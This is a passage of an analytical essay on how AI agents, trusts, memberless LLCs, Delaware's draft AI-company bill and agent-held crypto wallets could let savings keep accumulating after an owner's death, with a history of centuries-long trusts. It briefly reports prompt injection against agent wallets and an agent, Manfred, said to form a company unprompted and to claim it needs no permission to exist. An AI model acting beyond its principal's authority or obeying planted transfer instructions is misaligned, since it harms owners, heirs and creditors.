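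The agent doesn't own the money in any of these cases. Courts enforce property rights for people and for legal entities such as companies. Software is neither, so it can't be sued or sue someone who takes money from it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe a problem that would remain even if legislators changed this. AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge, and what looks like a single agent is often several instances running on different models. If the woman's agent owned her shares and its provider started a second copy the next morning, a court would have to decide which copy was the owner.

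### An ordinary account

Under ordinary agency law, an agent's authority ends when the principal dies. Even a durable power of attorney, which stays in force if the principal loses the capacity to manage her affairs, ends at her death. After that, only the executor named in her will, or an administrator if she left no will, can act for her estate.

Under US law, though, an individual's death ends her agent's authority only once the agent has notice of it, according to the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an influential summary by the American Law Institute. This protects a stockbroker who buys shares for a client on Tuesday without knowing that she died on Monday. The Restatement also treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, so presumably it is the brokerage that must have notice. When the daughter sends in a death certificate, the brokerage will normally freeze the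 account and reject further orders from the AI. If nobody tells the brokerage, the AI can carry on, which is how the woman's agent could still be reinvesting in 2072.

Legislators could be stricter about what knowledge the law attributes to software. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill on companies managed by AI, would presume that an AI agent knows any fact it possesses or can derive from its abilities and training. If a similar rule applied to brokerage accounts, it would be hard to argue that an agent with access to the woman's email had no notice of her death.

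Once in control, the executor pays for the funeral, then settles the principal's debts and taxes, and only then distributes the rest under her will. If she left no will, state law gives the money to her spouse and children, or to more distant relatives if she had neither. If she had no relatives that the law recognises, the state takes it. If she named her daughter as beneficiary on the account itself, the money passes directly to the daughter, although creditors can sometimes still reach it.

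Suppose the woman owed $1.5 million after a long illness. Without the $800,000 surplus, her estate would have been worth $1.2 million, so her creditors would have lost $300,000 and her daughter would have inherited nothing. With it, her creditors are paid in full and her daughter inherits $500,000. The estate also takes any gains or losses after her death. A surplus in an ordinary account therefore isn't lost to the family, but the woman didn't get to use it while she was alive.

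If no heir comes forward, the account should eventually pass to the state under unclaimed property law. US states require brokerages to hand over accounts whose owners have been out of contact for a set period, commonly three to five years. The state then holds the assets for the owner or her heirs, who can still claim them, but it often sells the shares, which ends the reinvestment.

An active AI agent might prevent this. Under the Revised Uniform Unclaimed Property Act (2016), a model law that several states have adopted, logging in to an account or changing its investments counts as a sign that the owner is still interested in her property, but automatic reinvestment of dividends doesn't. The act also presumes that an owner's representative is acting on her behalf. An agent that kept logging in could therefore keep a dead woman's account from ever looking abandoned, unless a court or regulator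 decided that its logins didn't count.

### A trust that goes on saving

Now suppose she put the $2 million into a trust for her daughter before she died. The trustee becomes the legal owner, with authority that comes from the trust, so her death doesn't end that authority as it would with an ordinary account. If the terms require the trustee to reinvest most of the income until 2171, the trustee must do so, provided that local law allows a trust to last that long. Many US states have relaxed or repealed the old rule that would have prevented this.

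The trustee can hire an AI agent to choose the investments, and may have little reason to complain if the agent is too patient. Suppose the terms release 0.5% of the fund a year to the daughter and her descendants, and the trustee charges 1% a year. The trustee receives twice as much as the family every year. If the arrangement lasted forever, two-thirds of the money, in present value, would go to the trustee in fees. After 50 years, the trustee would have received 35% of it and the family 18%, and the other 47% would still be in the fund.

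An AI cannot itself be the trustee under current law, according to the trusts lawyer Steve Murphy in the podcast episode *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?* (2025). Most US states allow only individuals and certain entities, such as banks and trust companies, to serve. Lloyd Brown reaches the same conclusion for English law in *AI and trusteeship* (2025). English trustees may delegate some of their work, but the law assumes that whoever does it is a legal person who can answer for mistakes. Brown would therefore limit AI to operational tasks, such as keeping records or calculating what each beneficiary is due.

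Brown also argues that a trustee's duties require human judgement. A trustee has to be fair both to beneficiaries who live on the income and to those who will receive the capital later, a balance that an over-patient agent gets wrong. Brown thinks that an AI might maximise returns without appreciating what fairness requires, and that it can't tell a trustee when to pay money out. Brown cites *Nestlé v National Westminster Bank* (1993), in which a bank acting as trustee misunderstood its powers and failed to review a family's investments. The heir who sued lost because she couldn't prove she had suffered a loss.

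The bank's staff were human, so the case is also evidence that human trustees can neglect a fund for years with few consequences for themselves. Brown's argument about legal personality is hard to dispute, but the claim that such decisions are beyond AI's current capabilities isn't based on any test of what AI can do. It also may not stay true for long. Anselmo Reyes, whom Brown criticises, thinks AI could be an acceptable trustee for many trusts if human "protectors" assisted it. Legislators would still have to decide whom the daughter could sue if the AI treated her unfairly.

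### An AI trained on the dead

In a May 2025 article in *Trusts & Estates*, Murphy and David Hirsch, a colleague at the law firm McGuireWoods, proposed a way around the ban. While she is alive, the settlor trains an AI on her emails, texts, journals and answers to hypothetical questions, so that it can predict what she would decide. A limited liability company (LLC) serves as trustee. A human manages the company, but its operating agreement (the contract that governs it) requires the manager to follow the AI's directions. In versions that give the AI less power, it only advises a human trustee or shares decisions with one.

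Murphy gives the example of Beryl Buck, who left a fortune to help needy people in one California county. The fortune's value soared after her death, and the trustees considered spending some of it in other counties. The courts had to work out what she would have wanted. If she had left a settlor-trained AI, the trustees could have asked it instead.

Murphy describes the human manager as a safeguard against the AI's errors, though the operating agreement requires the manager to obey the AI. To be much of a safeguard, the manager must be able to overrule the AI. But if the manager can do so whenever its answer seems wrong, the dead settlor is only giving advice. The settlor's control would also depend on who owned the LLC after she died, because an owner can normally replace the manager or amend the agreement.

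The AI would also be guessing about anything she had never decided, such as how much to leave her daughter, and after 2071 nobody could check the guess with her.

Murphy also argues that if the settlor keeps too much control through the AI, the tax authorities may count the trust as part of her taxable estate, and the trust may fail to protect the money from creditors. Some of the surplus would then go to taxes or creditors. In McGuireWoods' summary of the article, Murphy and Hirsch conclude that a well-structured version appears possible, but that the real question may be "whether it should be".

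An AI might also serve as a trust director, someone who makes certain decisions for the trustee to carry out. According to FFI Practitioner's *The Fiduciary Vacuum*, 47 states allow trust directors. In many places, the director need not owe the beneficiaries a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in their interests, and the law protects a trustee who follows the director's instructions. If the director were an AI that kept reinvesting, the daughter might have nobody to hold responsible.

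In *Algorithmic Dead Hands*, the legal scholar Zachary Catanzaro (2024) argues that systems like these would create a new kind of perpetuity, meaning property that a past owner's terms tie up for too long. Catanzaro says legislators weakened the limits on dead owners' control of property without anticipating technology that could carry out a person's intentions after death. Catanzaro expects extreme concentrations of wealth, as well as property that nobody can freely sell, and wants states to reconsider those reforms.

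This argument has some merit. A written instruction eventually meets a situation its author didn't foresee, and living people then have to decide what to do, as they did with Buck's money. An AI trained on the settlor would always have an answer, so living people might never get to decide. But the trustee of a fund like the woman's can sell shares at any time, so the AI would tie up the fund's total value rather than any particular property. People would also have to follow the AI's answers only because a trust or company agreement required it. A legislature that limited how long the trust could last would also limit the AI's control.

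Some trusts may have no human beneficiary. Trust law has traditionally required beneficiaries, and Bridget Crawford argues in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* (2026) that this rule was meant to ensure that someone with a legal claim was watching the trustee. US law now allows trusts for pets and various other purposes. Crawford thinks it most likely also allows a trust to maintain an AI companion (a chatbot that someone treats as a friend or partner) in perpetuity.

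Suppose the woman leaves her $2 million to keep her companion running, which costs $1,000 a year. At a 5% return, the fund earns $100,000 in the first year, so the trustee reinvests $99,000, less fees. The companion has no use for the extra money and can't go to court. The company that runs it could raise the price, and the trustee might have little reason to resist. Crawford, who argues that trusts like this concentrate power in trustees, would limit how long the trusts last and how much money they hold.

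### A company with no members

An LLC's owners are its members. If the woman had kept her $2 million in an ordinary LLC with herself as the only member, her executor would take over her interest and could normally get at the money. In articles published in 2014 and 2015, the law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a way to create a company that no human owns or controls. Applied to the woman's savings, it would work like this:

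1. She forms an LLC with herself as its only member and transfers the $2 million to it.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever her AI agent decides.
3. The agreement says that the company will continue even if it has no members.
4. She resigns as a member.

The LLC still owns the money, so nobody has to treat the software as a legal person. But the software makes every decision, and the LLC has no members left who could change its instructions. The company would continue unchanged after the woman's death in 2071.

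The obvious objection is that LLC laws generally dissolve a company that has no members. Under the uniform act that many states follow, this happens after 90 days. Bayern reads that rule as a default that the operating agreement can override. Sceptics can reply that an operating agreement is an agreement among members. They can also argue that legislators made the rules flexible to help members run their businesses, not to let companies operate without them. If a company with no members held $2 million and the principal had left an heir, a judge might well prefer the sceptics' reading.

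A variation uses two LLCs, each the only member of the other, so that each still has a member on paper once the humans withdraw. This meets the wording of the statute better, but a court could still treat the arrangement as a sham. The companies would also have to pay state fees and file tax returns, and a state can dissolve a company that stops doing so.

Even if the construction worked, the woman's heirs might keep a claim. Under the uniform act, a member who resigns normally keeps her right to receive distributions, and that right would pass to the woman's daughter unless the woman had given it up. But the daughter couldn't demand a distribution, so she would receive nothing if the agent never made one.

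Officials and lawyers have given different but compatible answers about how much of this is already possible. John Nay, the head of the AI company Norm Ai, co-wrote a 2023 essay in *Science* arguing that nothing in the law of several states clearly prevents an AI from operating a company with no human in charge. Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told a state commission that an AI probably couldn't start an LLC there because the process includes various "human touches", according to Government Technology. Both can be right because in Bayern's construction a human starts the company and software only runs it.

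### Delaware's draft

In *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) propose a new kind of company that an AI could manage openly. An artificial intelligence company, or AIC, could hold property and make contracts while an AI agent ran its daily affairs. Its single member, a person or an entity, would be responsible for keeping it adequately funded. Delaware would test the idea in a supervised 30-month programme.

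The draft bill would permit AI management but block Bayern's construction. An AIC with no member must dissolve, and the operating agreement can't change that rule. One AIC can't be a member of another, so two AICs can't be members of each other. An individual's membership ends when she dies.

So if the woman were the member of an AIC when she died in 2071, the company would have to pay its debts and close, and the AI couldn't lawfully go on saving. The draft is less clear about the next steps. Her legal representative "may" wind the company up but isn't required to, and the company must distribute whatever is left to "the member", although by then there isn't one. The money would presumably go to her estate. The company may keep operating for a reasonable time while it closes, so an executor who was slow to act, or didn't know about the company, could leave the AI in charge for a while.

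An owner could avoid this by making another entity the member. An AIC has perpetual duration under the draft, and its member may be a corporation, an LLC or a statutory trust (a business entity with a trust-like structure). None of these ends when its founder dies. Only entities may apply during the test programme, so the woman would have to use one. Her heirs would then inherit her interest in that entity. If they controlled it, they could have the AIC pay out its money, as long as enough remained to meet the capital rules. If she had bound the entity by long-lasting trust terms, the AIC could go on saving.

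None of this is law yet. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reported on 19 November that nobody had introduced the draft in the General Assembly. In July, Jenkins (2026) expected it to be introduced in 2027, and asked why anyone would want to protect the owners of such companies from liability. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October asking for documents about the proposal.

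### The people behind "Manfred"

Some developers say their agents already have companies. On 1 May 2026 ClawBank, a project that builds financial tools for AI agents, announced on X that its agent Manfred had formed a company without direct instruction. JBizNews reports that ClawBank cited the registration of Aineko LLC in Ohio. The developer behind the project is Justice Conder, who also founded Fraction Software LLC of Kent, Ohio, according to Claw Times. Conder said that, to the company's knowledge, no AI agent had formed its own corporation before.

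Manfred's application for a tax number should name a person, although a post under Manfred's name, quoted in Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*, reads "I do not need permission to exist." According to Claw Times, Manfred got the number by filing Form SS-4 with the Internal Revenue Service. For a private company, that form must name a responsible party who is a human being with their own taxpayer number, even if software typed in every answer. If Aineko LLC has a human member, Manfred runs the company but doesn't own it, and the member's heirs would inherit that member's interest in the usual way.

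Meow, a financial technology company, sells a similar arrangement to anyone who wants it. Its announcement, *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026), says each agent can run its own LLC, and each LLC can have its own account and card. *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026), by Archetype, a Meow investor, describes an AI agent opening a US bank account from a single prompt. The agent did nearly everything, but a human had to sign off on the verification documents. In both the announcement's title and Archetype's account, the agent acts for a human customer, whose heirs would have a claim.

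An AI agent can also run a business without owning it, as human managers do. Quinn describes Luna, an agent that sets prices and hires staff at Andon Market, an experimental shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026.

A human's name on the paperwork helps mainly by giving an executor or a court somewhere to start looking. If the woman's agent opened a company for her in 2050 and she forgot about it, her daughter might never learn that it existed and so never claim it, even though it would still belong to the estate.

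### A wallet that only the agent can open

Manfred also has a cryptocurrency wallet that it reportedly controls without a bank or exchange in between. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, now offers a tool to "give any agent a wallet", in the words of a headline Molly White quotes in *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material*.

A wallet of this kind is really a private key, a long secret number that authorises transfers. The computers that maintain the currency check that the right key has signed a transfer, but not who owns the coins or whether that person is alive. Suppose the woman turned her $2 million into cryptocurrency, let her agent create the key, and kept no copy herself. When she dies, the coins belong to her estate, as her shares would have. But only the agent can move them, because her executor doesn't have the key.

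A brokerage will transfer shares if a court orders it to. The only equivalent of a brokerage here is the company that runs the agent. If the company stores the key or can read it from the agent's memory, a court can order the company to give the key to the executor. If the key is inside hardware that even the company can't read, a court can order the company to instruct the agent to pay the estate, but can't make the agent comply. Switching the agent off might destroy the only copy of the key, in which case the estate would own $2 million that nobody could spend.

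Unclaimed property law doesn't help much either, because it requires whoever holds the property to turn it over to the state, and there may be no bank or exchange holding the woman's wallet. Her creditors would have the same difficulty as her daughter.

Anyone who copied the key could take the coins without owning them. Someone might also persuade the agent to send them. White's post responds to Coinbase's tool with a joke instruction telling an agent that the best possible investment is to transfer all its assets to her. Security researchers call such attacks prompt injection and take them seriously. A living owner might notice that her balance had fallen to zero and report a theft. After her death, the agent could face such attempts for decades with no one watching the account.

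Copies make this worse, because if the provider moves the agent to a new server and fails to delete the old version, both versions can spend the coins. The currency's network will accept whichever transfer arrives first. Arbel and colleagues raise the question of which copy is the "real" agent when they discuss legal responsibility, but the answer would not affect which transfer the network accepts.

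### State bills on AI ownership

Several states have considered laws to prevent software from owning property. Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thad Claggett introduced in 2025, would declare that AI systems are not persons. It would bar them from owning property, holding a leadership position in a business or bearing liability, according to Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*. Claggett told News From The States that courts need to be able to blame the human who did wrong, "not some machine that somebody hid behind".

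A committee heard the bill on 21 October and 4 November 2025, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by 31 December 2026, when Ohio's two-year legislative session ends. Missouri legislators introduced a similar bill, H.B. 1462, which would also prevent AI systems from owning property, Fox News reports. Idaho has already enacted a law, H.B. 720 of 2022, that denies personhood to AI, animals and inanimate objects. Utah passed a comparable law in 2024.

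A ban on AI ownership would do little about surplus patience, because an over-patient agent can manage money that it doesn't own. In the cases above, the owner is an estate, a trustee or a company. Ohio's ban on AI leadership in business would have more effect, although no statute can stop a wallet from accepting a valid key. Ohio's ban would bar the arrangement that Delaware wants to test and probably Bayern's as well, but it might not cover Murphy and Hirsch's version, because the manager there is human, at least on paper.

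### Who can take the surplus

The $800,000 that the woman never wanted to save could go to quite different people:

| Where she left the money | Legal owner after her death | Who can get the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Her estate, then her heirs | Creditors first, then heirs; the state if there are none |
| Trust for her family | The trustee, on the family's behalf | The family, when the terms release it; the trustee, through fees |
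| Trust for an AI companion | The trustee | The trustee and the companion's operator, through fees |
| Company with a member | The company | Whoever inherits or controls the member's interest, after the company's creditors |
| Company with no members | The company, if a court accepts it | The agent's operator, through fees; probably her heirs if a court dissolves it |
| Wallet that only the agent can open | Her estate | Whoever obtains the key or can direct the agent; nobody if the key is lost |

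The company that operates the agent can profit in every row of the table if it charges a percentage of the balance. At 0.25% a year, it would earn $5,000 from the woman's $2 million each year that nobody reported her death. It is also the most likely to notice that she has stopped answering her agent's messages, but if it asked why and learned that she had died, it would lose the fee.

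## What happened to funds that were told to accumulate for centuries?

Long before AI, people tried to keep money growing long after their deaths. None of the four best-known funds reached the size projected from compound interest. Most grew too slowly, and the courts stopped the one that grew fastest. A good AI manager might have prevented some of the slow growth, but it couldn't have overruled the courts. These funds are famous because their founders' plans were extreme, so they aren't a fair sample of long-lived trusts.

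### Four funds

Peter Thellusson, a London merchant and financier, left about £600,000 when he died in 1797. His will required trustees to reinvest all the income until the last of nine living male descendants had died (Sitkoff 2005, *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income*). The trustees would then divide the fund into three parts for later descendants, according to *Rule Against Perpetuities Applied to Trusts*. A well-known forecast put the final sum between £19 million and £38.4 million. The family sued, and its lawyers accused Thellusson of "posthumous avarice", but the House of Lords upheld the will in 1805. When the last of the nine died in 1856, the fund held less than £1 million. After another lawsuit, two great-grandsons shared it.

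When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000, or about $4,400, each to Boston and Philadelphia. He wanted the cities to lend the money to young tradesmen at 5% and reinvest the interest for 100 years, then spend most of the fund on public works and let the rest grow for another century. Franklin calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after 100 years. If the city then spent £100,000, the remaining £31,000 would grow to about £4.06 million by the end of the second century, or $18 million at the exchange rate of his time. Sitkoff reports that by 1990 Boston's fund held less than $5 million and Philadelphia's less than half as much. The first payouts had helped fund a technical school in Boston and a science museum in Philadelphia. Franklin left the final balances to the two cities and their states.

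Wellington Burt, a lumber baron from Saginaw, Michigan, died in 1919 with a fortune that newspapers have put at $40 million to $90 million. He left most of his children only small allowances and held back the bulk of the estate until 21 years after the death of the last surviving grandchild born in his lifetime. That grandchild died in 1989, and in 2011 twelve descendants shared about $100 million. US prices had risen about 13-fold since 1919, so the fund had lost at least four-fifths of its purchasing power.

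Readers of a 2011 post on the legal blog The Faculty Lounge, *Remote Descendants and the Real Beneficiaries of Long-Term Trusts*, disagreed about the reason, and only the trust's accounts could settle the question. One reader thought the trustees had robbed the heirs. Another replied that much of the money was probably in the family business, and that Michigan lumber had not been a good investment.

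Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, wanted income from enormous funds to finance governments in place of taxes. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Trust of Holdeen* (1979) describes how, between 1945 and 1955, he put fairly modest sums into five trusts that were to last between 500 and 1,000 years and benefit Pennsylvania. A trust from 1945 would pay a five-hundredth of its income to the Unitarian Universalist Association, a liberal religious organisation, in the first year, two five-hundredths in the second, and so on. It would reinvest the rest until 2444, when Pennsylvania would receive everything.

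Holdeen started this trust with bonds worth $38,700. At a steady 5% return, with no fees or taxes, they would grow to about $8 billion by 2444 with the gradual payments, or about $1.5 quadrillion if the trust paid out nothing. A 1,000-year trust whose payments rose half as quickly would also pass $1 quadrillion, so people had some reason to worry about the longer trusts. Marginal Revolution's *The magic of compound interest* (2011) reports that in 1961 the New York Times warned that another Holdeen trust, a thousand-year trust for Hartwick College in New York State, "could ultimately shatter the nation's financial structure".

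Holdeen's money grew quickly. In *Holdeen v. Ratterree* (1960), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York put the 1945 trust at about $750,000 after 13 years. That would be growth of about 26% a year, but the true rate was lower because the trust had also absorbed the assets of an earlier one. By one estimate, the Pennsylvania trusts eventually held more than $12 million.

Most beneficiaries of Holdeen's trusts wanted money sooner, according to Now I Know's *Franklin's Interest*. In a similar case, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania (1964) considered a will that delayed the final payment to a Masonic charity for 400 years, and found that accumulating for so long was unreasonable and served no charitable purpose. In 1979 the same court upheld a ruling that Holdeen's instructions to accumulate had been void from the start. Holdeen had directed that any income the trusts could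 not lawfully accumulate should go to the Unitarian Universalists, so they received all of it. The religious magazine UU World reports that Holdeen money has supported social projects in India since 1984.

Holdeen told the federal court in 1960 that the trust would eventually accumulate too much and that courts would then end it.

### Where the growth went

| Fund | Yearly growth needed to meet the forecast | Yearly growth achieved |
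|---|---|---|
| Thellusson | 6.0% (for £19 million) | Under 0.9% |
| Franklin, Boston | 5% | About 4.3% |
| Franklin, Philadelphia | 5% | About 4% |
| Burt | No known forecast | 1% or less |
| Holdeen, 1945 trust | No known forecast | Up to 26%, for 13 years |

The Franklin figures assume that each city spent the share Franklin intended after the first century. On that assumption, Boston's fund grew only about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than its target, but over 200 years this left the final sum almost three-quarters below target.

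A trustee's fee could easily explain a gap of that size. According to Sitkoff, the Chicago trust company Northern Trust charged $28,500 a year to manage $3 million in 2004, or about 0.95%. If a fund earns 4% a year after fees instead of 5%, it ends up 43% smaller after 59 years, 85% smaller after 200 and more than 99% smaller after 500.

Such costs can be hard to escape, as a current case shows. Richard Wells, an Oil City banker, set up a perpetual charitable trust to support the Virginia Military Institute. Between 2010 and 2020, the trust paid its trustee about $18,500 a year on roughly $2 million, according to LexBlog's *In re Tr. B Under Agreement of Richard H. Wells*. Those fees came to nearly a third of the $639,314 that the trust paid to the institute's foundation. The foundation asked a court to end the trust, but Nonprofit Issues' *Court Affirms Trial Court Decision Denying Termination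 of Charitable Trust* reports that Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld the trial court's refusal because the burdens weren't unreasonably out of proportion to the benefits.

Fees alone can't explain Thellusson's result. At 5% a year, £600,000 would have become about £10.7 million by 1856, and a 1% fee would still have left about £6 million. Poor investment and litigation probably account for much of the rest, but Sitkoff doesn't give separate figures for them. Thellusson wanted the trustees to buy land, so the fund's growth depended on rents and land prices. The trust also remained under court supervision, which added costs. The legal historian Lawrence Friedman, whose 2023 essay Adam Hirsch reviewed on Jotwell, argues that instructions to accumulate invite lawsuits, and that even unsuccessful ones use up capital.

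Until recently, the law also encouraged trustees to put too much into mortgages and bonds, which are usually safer than shares but grow more slowly. Franklin's plan had the further weakness that it depended on lending to young tradesmen. As factories replaced small workshops, fewer of them wanted his loans, and the cities had to find other uses for the money.

A court ordered only Holdeen's trusts to stop accumulating. The House of Lords allowed Thellusson's fund to accumulate, and no court ban on accumulation contributed to the shortfalls in Burt's and Franklin's funds.

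### How the law limited the dead

Medieval governments were the first to deal with owners that never died. *The Dead Hand and the Law of Trusts in the Nineteenth Century* (Alexander, 1985) explains that land given to a religious body fell into "mortmain", French for "dead hand", because such bodies existed indefinitely. A feudal lord usually collected a payment when a tenant died and the heir took over the land, so he lost that income permanently when a monastery acquired it. English statutes of 1279 and 1290 therefore restricted transfers of land to the church without permission.

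The rule against perpetuities, which English judges developed from 1682, limits how far into the future a person can decide who will own property. Whether each future owner will get the property must be certain no later than 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the gift took effect. Lawyers call this period "lives in being plus 21 years". *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust*, by Dukeminier and Krier, explains that a father could tell which of his living relatives to trust with the family land, but knew nothing about those not yet born. The judges added 21 years so that the next generation could reach adulthood.

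Suppose the woman in our example dies in 2071 and her will puts her $2 million in trust. The income goes to her daughter, aged 50, for life, and then to the daughter's children for their lives. The capital then goes to whichever of the daughter's grandchildren are alive.

Under the traditional rule, that last gift is void. The daughter might have another child in 2073 who lives until 2160, and nobody would know until then which grandchildren would get the capital. By that time, everyone in the family who was alive in 2071 might have been dead for more than 21 years. A woman of 50 is unlikely to have another child, but even a remote possibility of such a delay voids the gift.

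A careful lawyer would instead set the trust to end 21 years after the death of the last of her relatives who were alive in 2071. If the youngest were a one-year-old who lived to 90, the trust could run until 2181. Burt's will used much the same formula, which let him legally make his family wait 92 years.

The rule did not limit saving within the period it allowed. After an outcry over Thellusson's will, Parliament limited the saving itself through the Accumulations Act of 1800. A settlor could order trustees to accumulate income for only one of four periods: the settlor's own life, 21 years after the settlor's death, the childhood of someone alive at that death, or the childhood of someone who would be entitled to the income as an adult. If the woman chose the 21-year option, her trustees would have to stop reinvesting in 2092, though the trust could last much longer.

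Some American states copied the act, but most later allowed accumulation for as long as the rule against perpetuities permitted. Charities were exempt from both limits, so the Pennsylvania court instead asked whether Holdeen's plan was reasonable. Some would-be founders have tried to use that exemption. Sitkoff describes a Texas will that ordered 346 years of accumulation to provide a million-dollar trust fund for every American adult. In 2004 a court held that this wasn't a charitable purpose, so the ordinary rule applied and the gift failed.

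Living beneficiaries can also end a trust, but how easily depends on where they are. In *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), a young man had inherited stock with instructions to reinvest the dividends until he was 25. He asked for everything at 21, and the court agreed. English law has since allowed beneficiaries to end a trust if they are all legally competent adults and all consent. Since 1958, English courts have also been able to consent on behalf of children and people not yet born, if ending or changing the trust would benefit them.

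In *Claflin v Claflin* (1889), a son who was due to receive part of his inheritance at 30 asked for it early. The Massachusetts court refused because his father had chosen the delay. Under this approach, which many American states adopted, beneficiaries can't end a trust early, even if they all agree, if doing so would defeat an important purpose of the person who created it. Model laws have since made it harder to show such a purpose, but American beneficiaries still have less power to end a trust early than English ones.

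Suppose the daughter is the only beneficiary of the woman's trust, but the trust reinvests all its income until the daughter is 70. At 50, she could demand the money in England, but in a state that follows *Claflin* she might have to wait another 20 years while the surplus grew. Alexander argues that courts can't protect both the donor's freedom and the recipient's, and that property law gives them no objective way to choose. But the donor is dead and can't change her mind, which is a strong practical reason to let the living decide, at least if the delay serves no purpose that still matters to them.

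### Why many states repealed the limits

Until 1986, wealthy families could avoid estate tax by leaving property in trust for several generations. Congress then introduced a separate tax on money that skipped a generation, but exempted the first $1 million each person gave. It put no time limit on exempt trusts because it relied on state law to end them.

This gave families a strong reason to want trusts that never ended. If a 40% tax applied in full at each generation, a family would have 13% of its money left after four generations, ignoring growth. A trust within the exemption would keep all of it. Cronan, in *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus*, puts the 2023 exemption at $12.92 million per person, or almost $26 million for a married couple. Banks and lawyers in many states pressed legislators to repeal the rule against perpetuities so that they could compete for trust business.

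Three states, Idaho, South Dakota and Wisconsin, allowed perpetual trusts before 1986, but people seldom created them. This is good evidence that tax savings caused the boom more than a wish to control distant descendants did. The old rule also had few defenders when the banks wanted it repealed. Whiteley (2023), in *Perpetuities in an Unequal Age*, attributes this partly to the rule's complexity, since few people knew what it did.

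By 2014, 19 states and the District of Columbia allowed trusts to last forever (Waggoner 2014, *Congress Promotes Perpetual Trusts*). Eight more states set limits of 360 to 1,000 years. Florida chose 360, and Dukeminier and Krier quote a Florida law professor who had heard that legislators multiplied an earlier 90-year limit by four. The professor suspected the story was untrue but was sure the number was arbitrary.

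Some of these laws may be unconstitutional. Nine state constitutions ban "perpetuities", and five of those states have passed laws permitting perpetual trusts anyway, according to The Faculty Lounge's *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts* (2014), which summarises research by Sitkoff and Steven Horowitz. A court could declare such a trust void long after its founder's death.

Nobody knows how much money perpetual trusts hold. In the best-known estimate, Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach found that by 2003 about $100 billion had moved into states that repealed the rule, roughly a tenth of all the trust assets that banks and trust companies reported. That figure includes ordinary trusts that moved to the same states, and it leaves out companies that manage a single family's trusts, because they don't report to federal regulators. Cronan cites $367 billion for South Dakota alone at the end of 2020,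 but that covers every kind of trust in the state.

The same research suggests that the founders of these trusts expected them to save income. States gained money after repeal only if they did not tax the income retained by trusts with out-of-state founders. Such a tax would matter little to a founder who planned to pay out all the income each year. Still, most professionally drafted perpetual trusts allow trustees to accumulate income but don't require it. Beneficiaries can press for payments and sue a trustee who abuses this discretion. A perpetual trust may therefore not save forever, although an over-patient agent advising the trustee could make it do so.

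### The argument over perpetual trusts

In 2010 the American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and academics, called the movement towards perpetual trusts "ill advised". It proposed that trusts should generally end once the settlor and all beneficiaries up to two generations younger have died. *Curtailing Dead-Hand Control* (Waggoner, 2010) reports on the case for keeping a limit.

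Waggoner's main objection is that a family trust eventually becomes a trust for strangers. If each couple has two children and generations are 25 years apart, the trust could have about 450 living beneficiaries after 150 years, 7,000 after 250 and 114,500 after 350. Most would never have heard of each other, and each could sue the trustee. The bank in charge would probably have changed hands several times. The terms would also become outdated, just as a will from 1650 could not have anticipated adoption or surrogacy. Waggoner accepts that some trusts let beneficiaries pass their shares directly to their own descendants, which would reduce the number of beneficiaries but give up the tax exemption.

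The usual reply is that the old rule handled these problems poorly. Shepard (2012), in *Which the Deader Hand*, compares it to using a medieval barber's amputation saw when a surgeon's scalpel would do. Judges devised the rule largely to keep land on the market, but modern trustees can nearly always sell what they hold. Dukeminier and Krier add that wealthy families such as the Rockefellers and Du Ponts kept their fortunes for generations despite the rule, and that only federal taxes could prevent this. They also cite the legal scholar Thomas Gallanis, who argues that some beneficiaries prefer a trust, perhaps because they manage money badly or fear creditors or a divorce.

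Shepard is right that the old rule was crude. Voiding a reasonable gift because a woman of 50 might have another child helped nobody. But the replies work better as a defense of long trusts in general than of saving. Selling land and buying shares keeps property on the market without giving the family any more to spend. A trust can protect beneficiaries from creditors and still pay them a good income.

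Suppose the woman's $2 million grows at 4.5% a year while the trust pays out 0.5%, as the over-patient agent did in the earlier example. After 150 years, the trust would hold about $1.5 billion, or more than $3 million for each of Waggoner's 450 beneficiaries. Yet each would receive only about $16,000 a year, because of the low payout rate rather than the number of descendants.

### What an AI manager would change

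An AI manager could probably reduce fees. If a fund earning 5% paid 0.25% a year instead of 1%, it would have about four times as much after 200 years. But the human or company serving as trustee might keep the savings.

AI could also prevent neglect, since it can check a portfolio every day and keep track of 114,500 beneficiaries. It would do less to correct overly cautious investing, because nearly every US state now lets trustees choose a mix of investments that suits the whole trust. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach found that trustees moved money from bonds into shares after this change in the law. Even without AI, a modern Thellusson could do much better than the original by using a low-fee index fund.

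But AI can't prevent wars, depressions or inflation, all of which can ruin a plan based on a steady 5% return. An AI could detect that Franklin's young tradesmen were disappearing, but someone with legal authority would still have to decide who should borrow the money instead. Descendants would have just as much reason to sue to break up the fund, and more if it grew faster. AI might also make their lawsuits cheaper.

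Legislators could also still intervene. Parliament limited accumulation within three years of Thellusson's death, although it didn't apply the new law to his will. Dukeminier and Krier note that the dead have power over property only because the living allow it.

The poor results of the old funds have made lawyers less worried about accumulation. Sitkoff quotes the English trusts scholar David Hayton, who wrote that fears about it "have proved groundless". Sitkoff also argues that a trust can build up a disproportionate fortune only if it earns more than all other investments, which is very unlikely. But a trust that earns the same return as everyone else can still outgrow other fortunes by spending less. If a trust and a family each start with $1 million and earn 5% a year, but the family spends 4% of its wealth a year and the trust spends nothing, the trust will have almost 50 times as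 much after 100 years.

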